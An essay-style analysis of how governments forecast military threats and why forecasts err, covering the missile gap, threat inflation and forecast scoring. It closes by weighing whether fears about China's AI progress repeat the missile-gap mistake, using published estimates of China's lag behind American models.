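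The deadline did not produce a fully ready force, because ministers kept limiting spending and protecting civilian trade. But it gave the services a common target, which the rolling ten-year assumption had never done. A target date can help a government even when the forecast behind it is rough, as long as the government is willing to pay for the preparations needed to meet it.

The greater danger is that people forget how rough the forecast was. NSC-68 explained how it had reached its estimate of 200 bombs, but "1954" was easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it. In discussions of "2027", people likewise confused a warning about a possible attack with an order about readiness. Planners can reduce this problem by giving a range of dates, stating the event each date refers to, and setting a day on which officials must review them. The Ten Year Rule was formally subject to annual review,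 but its assumption stayed in force unless someone overturned it. If a date instead expired unless officials renewed it, those who wanted to keep it would have to justify it.

Planning around a single year also favors whatever looks ready soonest. In 1934 and 1935 the British government wanted to impress Germany quickly, so it concentrated on the number of aircraft in front-line squadrons and neglected reserves. Scheme F corrected this in 1936 by adding far more reserves. In March 1938 the air minister proposed another remedy, asking the cabinet to accept a larger program as a long-term project so that he could expand the factories. He pointed out that the cabinet could slow or stop the program later. Extra factory capacity remains useful whether war comes early, late or not at all, although idle factories cost money.

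As a date approaches, planners may replace it with another. In August 2026, five months after the intelligence agencies reported no Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) called for a two-year sprint to rearm against China. Without predicting an invasion, it argued that the war with Iran had used up American munitions, that China sought the ability to take Taiwan by 2027, and that only cheap drones, sensors and similar systems could fill the gap in two years.

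The argument is sound for a war in 2027 or 2028. The paper also accepts that submarines and fighters remain relevant, and that some of its reforms should last. But if officials start a new two-year window every year, they will always have a reason to put off weapons that take longer to build. A submarine program with a 12-year lead time cannot help in 2028, but it has to start in 2026 to deliver by 2038.

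## Why do threat projections err, and what has reduced the errors?

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, and then expected hundreds of Soviet ICBMs that did not exist. A consistent tendency to exaggerate danger can't explain both errors. Many of the habits that cause such errors can push a forecast in either direction, so planners can't correct for them just by adding or subtracting a few years.

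### Mirror-imaging

In a 1999 textbook for analysts, Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, warned them not to assume that others will act as their own side would. He accepted that analysts with no better information may have to ask what they would do in a foreign leader's place, but he thought relying on the answer was dangerous. In 1977, for example, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Some analysts dismissed it because they could not see which enemy South Africa would use a bomb against, but the country went on to build six bombs.

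Mirror-imaging made that threat look too distant, but it can also make a threat look too large or too near. American bombers needed tanker aircraft to refuel them on the way to the Soviet Union, and American analysts assumed that Moscow, like Washington, cared most about striking across oceans. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviets would have 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of refueling in flight. According to Garthoff, it acquired only about 70. The same assumption led analysts to underestimate the Soviet force of medium bombers, which mainly threatened Europe and Asia. They expected it to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size.

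The political scientist Robert Jervis described a related error in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A government that means no harm tends to assume its rivals know this, so it sees their weapons as a sign of aggression. Governments also tend to see a rival's actions as more unified and planned than they are.

History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* provides some evidence of both errors. It describes a 1995 study by the Pentagon contractor BDM. Almost all the former Soviet officials BDM interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Because American missile silos stood close together and looked poorly protected, they had concluded that the missiles were meant to be fired before an attack could reach them. BDM also found that the Soviet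 defense industry had driven much of the growth in Soviet missile numbers, which American analysts had taken as a sign of aggressive aims. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded about the role of industry, and former officials have reasons to describe their old programs as defensive.

One way to detect mirror-imaging is to remove every fact about one's own country from the argument and see how much support the forecast still has. In the tanker case, it would have had very little. A country's own experience still has some value as evidence, though. The Soviets took almost exactly as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a bomb. Physics and engineering are similar everywhere, so one's own program is usually a better guide to how long a technical step takes than to whether another government wants to take it.

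### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) gives four criteria that distinguish it from ordinary caution. The table pairs each criterion with a way to check it before the forecast's outcome is known.

| Kaufmann's criterion | A possible check |
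|---|---|
| Claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible | Compare them with estimates by people who have no stake in the program |
| Claims take the worst case on several unrelated questions | List the questions and see whether any claim falls near the middle of the evidence |
| Evidence of a larger threat faces a lower standard | Ask whether the same source would be believed if it reported a smaller threat |
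| The reasoning is circular | Remove each conclusion from the evidence for the others |

The second criterion is useful because honest errors on unrelated questions should fall in both directions. If each of eight independent estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight are too high is 1 in 256. The calculation fails if the estimates share an assumption, so anyone making the charge has to show that the questions are separate.

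Kaufmann argued that the Bush administration's case for war with Iraq in 2002 and 2003 met all four criteria. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. They also described him as willing to attack the United States whatever the consequences. But Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that Iraq would be destroyed if it used such weapons. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies still thought an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely.

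A larger projected threat benefits the armed services, which can ask for more weapons to counter it, and the contractors that sell those weapons. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, the public rarely pushes back because the benefits of an expansive foreign policy go to a few groups, while the costs are spread across many people. A $10 billion program costs each of 150 million taxpayers about $67, which is too little to make most of them study its technical details, but the program can keep a company in business for years.

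Politicians have their own reasons to exaggerate threats. They often need the public to accept sacrifices, and *War in Iraq* (Freedman 2004) describes a long tradition of overstatement for this purpose. They may also fear blame, because failing to predict a major event usually brings more of it than predicting one that never happens (Tetlock and Mellers 2014, *Judging political judgment*).

Intelligence agencies can come under pressure too. In April 1950 CIA analysts judged that Soviet leaders would not necessarily attack even if they had 200 atomic bombs. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and Garthoff writes that the CIA gave up this judgment under pressure two months later. NSC-68 had used the estimate's figure of 200 bombs but ignored its assessment of Soviet intentions.

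An incentive to exaggerate threats does not prove that anyone did. Governments that want to save money have an incentive to understate them, as when Churchill pressed for a stronger Ten Year Rule while he was in charge of British spending. People may also overestimate threats without any motive. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners, at four military colleges. For example, he asked some of them how likely it was that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 questions he tested this way, they added up to 110 percent.

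This suggests that officials find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. They may therefore give a higher probability of an Iranian ICBM test by 2015 when asked whether Iran will test one by then than when asked whether it won't. Agencies could check for this bias with little effort by giving the two versions of a question to different analysts.

### Is the charge too easy to make in hindsight?

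A forecast can be wrong without being inflated. If analysts give each of ten events a 70 percent chance, about three should fail to happen. Critics who start from the failed forecasts will find exaggeration everywhere. Another Cato Institute essay comes close to doing this when it claims that every threat Americans have come to accept as significant in recent decades was then inflated. Soviet ICBMs are a counterexample, since American forecasts of their numbers were too low through most of the 1960s.

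Iraq shows how the objection can be partly right. Jervis thought analysts had good reasons to infer that Iraq probably had banned weapons, and that their main fault was being much too sure. Kaufmann wrote that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies, but this is hard to accept because their 2002 estimate wrongly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. His case is much stronger on the claim that nothing could deter Saddam, because that claim contradicted the agencies' judgment at the time. A fair charge of threat inflation has to rest on what forecasters could have known at the time.

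### Correcting the last error

After a public failure, officials often push analysts toward the opposite error. Tetlock and Mellers describe the lesson agencies tend to draw as "Whatever you do next time, don't make the last mistake." After missing much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, American analysts overestimated what was left of it in 2002.

A simple model shows why this does not improve forecasting. Suppose analysts raise an alarm whenever the strength of the evidence passes a threshold. Evidence strength follows one bell curve for real threats and another for harmless cases, with peaks one standard deviation apart. With the threshold halfway between the peaks, analysts catch 69 percent of real threats and raise false alarms in 31 percent of harmless cases. If they lower the threshold by half a standard deviation after a miss, they catch 84 percent of real threats but raise false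 alarms in 50 percent of harmless cases. Better evidence that moved the peaks two standard deviations apart would let them catch the same 84 percent with false alarms in only 16 percent of harmless cases.

Readers can recognize this error by comparing two successive forecasts and checking what analysts learned about the adversary in between. If the only new event was an inquiry into the last failure, the analysts have probably only moved the threshold. But a failure can also show how much a country is able to hide, as the failure over Iraq did in 1991. The right response is then usually to consider a wider range of possibilities that still includes small programs as well as large ones.

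### Silence read as concealment

Analysts may also treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the adversary is hiding something, as the Air Force did during the missile gap when the expected launch sites did not turn up. This suspicion can be reasonable, since some countries do hide weapons. But finding nothing should raise the estimated chance of a weapons program only if a country with a program would leave fewer traces than a country without one.

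Missing evidence does sometimes point to a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Without a secret program, they would probably have kept publishing, so the missing papers were evidence of one. Missile bases are different, because a good search should find them.

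Before a search begins, analysts can write down which results would make them lower their forecast. If no result would, the search can't test the forecast, and their confidence in it must have some other basis.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Garthoff thinks American analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. If the Soviets were building weapons to attack, American restraint would not make them build fewer.

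An invented arms race shows what can happen when a forecast leaves out the adversary's response. An adversary would build 200 missiles if left alone, and adds one for every two that its rival builds. The rival builds four missiles for every five that it expects the adversary to have. If the forecast is *F*, the adversary ends up with

*N* = 200 + 0.5 × 0.8*F* = 200 + 0.4*F*.

If the forecast is 200 missiles, the number the adversary first intended to build, the adversary builds 280 and the forecast looks too low. If the forecast is 500, the adversary builds 400, so the forecast looks only 25 percent too high, although it was two and a half times the original plan. The forecast matches the outcome only if it is about 333.

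The adversary may also respond by building fewer missiles. Suppose it cuts one planned missile for every two its rival builds, perhaps because it no longer expects to win. A forecast of 200 then leads to only 120 missiles, and an analyst who correctly reported the adversary's plans will look like an alarmist.

The Soviet officials in the BDM study said they had wanted more ICBMs than the United States because they believed Washington was trying to stay ahead. This supports the idea that they were reacting to the United States, but nobody knows how strongly, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to build. Analysts can at least forecast what the adversary will do both with and without the proposed program. McNamara did something similar when he estimated American deaths with and without a Soviet response to Nike-X. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two situations happens.

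### New evidence and tougher questions

New evidence from satellite photographs brought the clearest improvement. The photographs allowed accurate counts of existing Soviet launchers, but they could not show how many more launchers Soviet leaders would want.

Sometimes analysts improved an estimate by examining how others had made it. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members, while the American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a new study, and his analysts asked the military services to justify their figures in detail. Often they could not. The Air Force had counted aircraft and the Navy had counted ships, and neither had paid much attention to the number of people. The new estimate accepted Khrushchev's figure as "substantially correct". Since he had been truthful about his troops but had lied about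 his missiles, a general rule of trusting or distrusting him would not have worked.

### Dissents and rival teams

Recording a dissent lets policymakers know that informed people disagree and lets later readers check who was right. The Army and Navy were closer than the majority on Soviet ICBMs, and the State Department's intelligence bureau was closer on Iraq's nuclear program. But other dissents made estimates look too alarming or not alarming enough. In December 1960 the Air Force warned of a "very critical twenty-four month period" in which Moscow might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and retreat. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but it arose from Soviet weakness in long-range missiles, and the Soviets backed down.

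Famous dissents are often those that proved right, so they make dissent look more accurate than it is. Nobody appears to have scored a complete set of dissents, and some never reach the reader. In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, MacEachin recalls that his office tried to record a dissent from the 1986 projections of Soviet strategic forces. His analysts thought the projected forces would cost too much to allow the economic recovery that the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted. MacEachin was defending his own office's record, but the large Soviet replacement program forecast in those years did not happen.

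The evidence for rival teams is weaker. Team B, the best-known case, did badly, but one failure doesn't show that all rival teams are useless. Friedman's review of other research suggests that membership matters, because groups with varied views can reduce individual errors, while groups that already agree may become more extreme. If officials choose a team for its known opinion, it will probably repeat that opinion to them.

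### Stated probabilities

Since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has required American intelligence analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. The 2015 version also defines terms for likelihood as probability ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
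| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates probability from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might give an adversary a 50 percent chance of testing a missile within five years with high confidence, because the evidence is excellent and evenly balanced, or with low confidence, because there is almost no evidence. The planner faces the same risk today in both cases, but new evidence is more likely to change the low-confidence forecast.

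Standard words make a forecast clearer but not more accurate. Friedman asked a random group of officials to use a similar list of terms, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. Officials who gave percentages were also overconfident. The main advantage of stated probabilities is that someone can score them later, yet Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to score them systematically, worrying that the results would expose analysts to too much criticism.

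### Structured techniques and short training

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for reasoning about evidence. Heuer developed one of the best known, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. Analysts list all the plausible explanations, mark which pieces of evidence count against each, and favor the explanation with the least against it. In 2002, analysts concluded that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that weighing both explanations at once might have reduced the error.

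The government adopted such methods with little testing. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 2010 National Academies report that urged the government to start testing the techniques it routinely bought. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami ran such a test in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Analysts who had just learned Heuer's method and used it on a test problem were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had no training in it. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent. The experiment was small and used one artificial problem, so it does not show that Heuer's method fails in real work, but there is little evidence that it succeeds.

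Training in how to judge probabilities has done better. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading a text explaining that earlier participants had been far too certain. Their accuracy improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, almost entirely because they gave less extreme probabilities. Friedman measured the gain in the same survey, so nobody knows how long it lasted. He also cites a 2024 experiment by Kelly and Mandel in which six instructional videos made intelligence analysts more accurate.

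### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*. If *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

(*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

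*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) applied this score to real intelligence reports. For almost seven years, 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts. Outside experts then determined the outcomes. Of 3,881 judgments, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numerical probabilities. About a fifth of these were too vague to have a clear outcome, and a few more exclusions left 1,514 forecasts.

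The analysts' forecasts were very accurate, falling on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, with an average Brier score of 0.074. The analysts were also *underconfident*, which means that events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. Experienced analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. Replacing each probability with a more extreme one, such as 90 percent instead of 75 percent, removed most of the underconfidence. The researchers derived this correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

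Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the results showed much about forecasting in general. More than half of the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.01 or better, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. A larger Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The forecasts were again good but underconfident. The key judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest, which counts against the idea that easy topics explained the result.

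The largest experiments were the tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Several university teams competed to forecast world events, and Tetlock and Mellers led the winner, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events over two years. The best forecasters tended to stay the best, and they scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. People also did better if they had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information. The project assigned people to training at random, so better forecasters choosing to take it can't explain the benefit. The best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods.

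The officials Friedman surveyed did much worse. The table shows how often statements proved true when people gave them an 80 or 95 percent probability. The last column covers online workers who took the same survey as one class of officials.

| Stated probability | Good Judgment Project | Officials | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| 95% | 85% | 62% | 55% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, so most would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Even those who had read the two-minute warning averaged 0.274. Friedman measured quick intuitions, mostly about current facts, while managers and other experts had reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication. Intelligence analysts can also leave out of a report any question they have nothing useful to say about. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two groups.

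The right correction therefore depends on who is forecasting. Advice to be less certain would have helped 96 percent of Friedman's officials, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. An agency has to score its own forecasts to know which correction it needs. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organizations don't score theirs.

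### The missing evidence on long forecasts

Almost all the Canadian forecasts in the 2014 study covered less than a year, but the designers of a major weapon need threat forecasts for more than 20 years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, which included many forecasts of five years or more, the best forecasters explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 percent for the Canadian analysts, although the questions and working conditions also differed.

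Agencies can get some feedback sooner by breaking a long forecast into steps. A forecast of an ICBM in 2040 might include dates for an engine test, a first flight and the construction of a base, each with its own probability. If analysts repeatedly get the early dates wrong, they have a reason to revise the final date, though it may still be wrong even when the early ones are right, especially if it depends on a political decision.

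Comparing old forecasts can also reveal a predicted date that keeps getting later. Between 1946 and 1952, American estimates of what the Soviets could do in a war usually described an attack one and a half to two years away. Each estimate may have seemed reasonable by itself, but a reader who compared them would have noticed the pattern.

There is still no good experimental evidence that training, teamwork or structured techniques improve forecasts of ten or twenty years. A 20-year trial that began in 2026 would not produce results until 2046, while an average weapons program begun at the same time would reach initial operational capability in 2038.

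## Is the fear of a rival's AI a new missile gap?

Some critics of American AI policy think Washington is repeating the mistake it made about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to "win the AI race" if American development slows misjudge what China can do. A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on democracies to "pace", or deliberately slow, work on the most advanced AI. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

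The comparison with the missile gap rests on four claims:

1. Officials and experts believe that a rival is ahead, or close to it.
2. They believe this more firmly than the evidence allows.
3. The belief makes their own country develop a dangerous technology faster.
4. With better evidence, they would have slowed down or never started racing.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl applied this argument to AI in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022. Their historical cases were the fear of a German atomic bomb and the missile gap, which had convinced Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, that the United States was in a "desperate race". They accepted that physicists such as Leo Szilard were right to push for an American bomb in 1942, given how little anyone knew about Germany. But they thought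 better intelligence might have reduced the need for the American project, which cost 0.4 percent of the country's GDP in 1944, and might have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

They also thought such mistakes were especially likely with AI. Citing the AI expert Missy Cummings, they warned that a country could fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match it. They pointed out that people in Washington were warning of an "AI gap" while the United States and its allies still dominated talent, leading research and the chip supply chain.

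### Two overestimates

Both historical cases are overestimates of a rival, but American analysts also underestimated the Soviet Union, first on its atomic bomb and later on its ICBMs in the 1960s. Those two examples could support an equally convincing warning against complacency.

The chosen cases show that clever, well-informed people sometimes race when no rival is racing them. They can't show how often this happens, so they give little reason to think that today's fear of China is exaggerated. Belfield and Ruhl didn't claim that it is. They wrote that not every sprint is mistaken, and they wanted more intelligence on rivals and more skepticism about alarming claims.

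Montgomery and Yang (2026) argue in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the United States is making the opposite mistake and keeps underestimating its adversaries. They say the intelligence agencies did so again in the March 2026 threat assessment, mainly on cyber operations and Taiwan.

### What American officials have said

In that assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) described the United States as holding "the leading position" in AI innovation and China as "the most capable competitor". It said China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030 and is spreading AI through its economy using a large talent pool, extensive data and government money. It did not say how far behind China was or how likely China was to meet that goal.

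The year 2030 is therefore a Chinese goal, not an American forecast. It comes from a plan the Chinese government published in 2017, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says the agencies had already cited the goal in 2025. People could easily misread it, as many misread Xi Jinping's order to be ready for an invasion of Taiwan by 2027. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements.

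Politicians have used stronger language. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, said a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the more precise claim that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. He argued that if the United States slowed down, China was close enough to overtake it. Evidence that American models are better refutes the claim that China leads, but it is consistent with Sacks's claim that the American lead is small.

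### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by giving both the same tests. They find the date when the best American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the lag across dozens of tests is about six and a half months.

Other estimates of China's lag differ. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security site, put it at two to three months. A later report in The Cipher Brief gives three to six months for openly published Chinese models, but cites a longer estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic spoke of six to nine months on the Stanford FSI podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial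 Intelligence in National Security*.

| Source of estimate | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Asia Society; The Cipher Brief's opinion article | 2–3 months |
| Assessments of open models reported by The Cipher Brief | 3–6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | about 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, as reported by The Cipher Brief | about 7 months |
| Sacks; Chhabra | 6–9 months |

The two lowest estimates may not be independent, because the articles make the same argument in very similar words. Asia Society adds that the gap was once estimated at 12 to 14 months and has narrowed while the United States tightened limits on chip exports.

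On these figures, Sacks did not exaggerate how close China was. His range starts near the 80,000 Hours and Epoch figures and extends higher, so if anything he slightly overestimated the US lead. The uncertainty is also much smaller than it was for Soviet missiles. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, while the highest figure in the table is four and a half times the lowest.

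The missile gap is a better comparison for the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a model rivaling the best American ones. DeepSeek said training had cost only $6 million, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people concluded that China had caught up, but almost two years later it was still about half a year behind.

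A single test can also mislead. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes the excitement when the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept restricted, had scored 83.8 percent. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's result, and it covered only one kind of cyber skill.

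### Factories, power stations and talent

Qian examines several arguments that China will soon overtake the United States. Like the bomber estimates based on factory floor space, they depend on inferring what a country will produce from what it has.

AI needs a lot of electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. China also has many talented engineers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

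The third supposed advantage is data. Chinese and American companies use much the same internet text for the first stage of training, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Companies increasingly improve their models in a later stage, called post-training, which needs specialized data, so a large store of raw data is less useful. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026.

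These points make a sudden Chinese breakthrough less likely, but they don't rule one out. DeepSeek became famous for doing more with fewer chips.

### What published models reveal

Most Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download. American researchers can run these models on their own computers, test them and compare them with last year's American models, whereas nobody could examine a Soviet missile this way.

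Publication also makes bluffing harder. Americans couldn't inspect Khrushchev's missile factories, but outsiders can check claims about a published model within days. Cummings's warning still applies to models that companies keep private, and to military systems. Developers may also have trained a published model to do well on familiar tests, so researchers need new ones.

China's published models show only the minimum it can do, because a company or the military might have a better model that it hasn't released. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders can see little of China's private models, and that the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". It could be larger because American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

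Computing power limits how good a secret model could be, much as the need for construction workers limited a secret Soviet missile program. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 times. If China put all of its AI computing power into one secret project, and four companies shared the American total equally, the Chinese project would have about 44 percent as much as each American company under the first estimate and 25 percent under the second.

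That much computing power could train a dangerous model, so the limit is loose. It also depends on counting chips correctly, including any that Chinese companies have obtained despite export controls. According to The Cipher Brief, a congressional committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips.

Even an accurate measurement of the lag can't show how long it will last. Developers can shorten it through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese developers have used unauthorized access to American models to do this. Chhabra points out that a developer relying on distillation alone stays behind. One that stole the model itself would catch up, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight.

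### Counting the wrong thing

Some analysts also compare AI policy to the missile gap but accuse Washington of a different mistake. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, the United States focuses on model quality while China tries to spread AI through its economy. China's "AI Plus" plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, although it is unclear what those percentages measure. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also argues that the idea of a single race oversimplifies two different strategies, with the United States ahead in software and China in physical AI, such as robots.

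The military version of this argument is that armed forces take years to adopt a new technology, so a lead of a few months in the laboratory may make little difference on the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems. If one country gets a model six months earlier but takes two years longer to put it into service, its forces will have it 18 months after its rival's forces do.

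Access to the best models doesn't guarantee that a military can use them. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, then labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The evidence that China's military is adopting AI faster is much weaker. The Cipher Brief notes that the United States ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, but that figure describes civilian use. It also says that Beijing can immediately put its technology companies to work for the military, but that authority doesn't prove the resulting systems work. Outsiders can test a published Chinese model, but not how well a Chinese command center uses it. Arguments based on military adoption therefore depend on the part of China's AI effort that is hardest to check, and analysts could again fill the gaps with assumptions.

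*Red Lines*, another CNAS report, proposes judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. It finds that these models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, and that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Chhabra argues that if an American model becomes able to do serious harm, and China remains six to nine months behind, a Chinese model will probably be able to do the same harm six to nine months later.

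This is a good reason to strengthen cyber defenses and protect American models from theft, but a poor reason to build more powerful models faster, because China could then copy them sooner too.

### Would slowing down lose the lead?

Let *g* be the Chinese lag in months, and suppose both countries normally progress at the same speed. If the United States slows to a fraction *r* of that speed and China doesn't slow at all, China catches up after

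*g* / (1 − *r*) months.

If the rival is six and a half months behind and American progress slows to half speed, the rival catches up in 13 months. With the low estimate of a two-and-a-half-month lag, it catches up in five months, and with a nine-month lag, in 18. The disagreement over the lag therefore matters a great deal to anyone deciding how long a slowdown could last.

The formula assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which is doubtful if Chinese companies learn from American models. If half of China's normal progress came from following the United States, halving American speed would cut Chinese speed by a quarter. China would then need 26 months to close the same gap.

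Parrack thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could then give up some of its lead and still regain it. His argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It is also hard to reconcile with Asia Society's finding that China's lag has shrunk, unless copying has offset the American advantage.

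Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, thinks the missile comparison understates the danger. In an interview quoted in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), he argued that the United States could have made up a shortage of missiles by building more, but that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps build better AI.

If Brose is right, falling behind would be far more harmful, and a government should do more to avoid even a small chance of it. But his argument implies that the leading country's lead will grow, and none of the estimates of China's lag shows this happening yet. It may happen once AI systems do more of the research themselves. Brose's company would gain from a faster race, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

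### Would better evidence stop the race?

The belief in a race has influenced American policy. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and proposed removing regulations that might slow companies down. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI doesn't reliably do what people intend.

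It is harder to show that companies would go more slowly without this belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry promoted the idea. American AI companies also compete with one another. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore probably each other's most threatening commercial rivals, and learning that China was further behind wouldn't change that.

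Better evidence did not stop the earlier arms races. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb program, but no other scientist left for that reason. Kennedy continued to expand the American missile force after better intelligence showed that there was no missile gap.

Qian sees something similar today. Tests keep showing that Chinese models are behind, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. Several told her the United States needed a larger lead before it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer. They could write down a number now, along with the test they would use to measure it. Without that number, every measurement of the lead can become a reason to go faster, since a small lead looks dangerous and a large one looks worth extending.

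## How far do the defense lessons apply to planning by AI capability forecasts?

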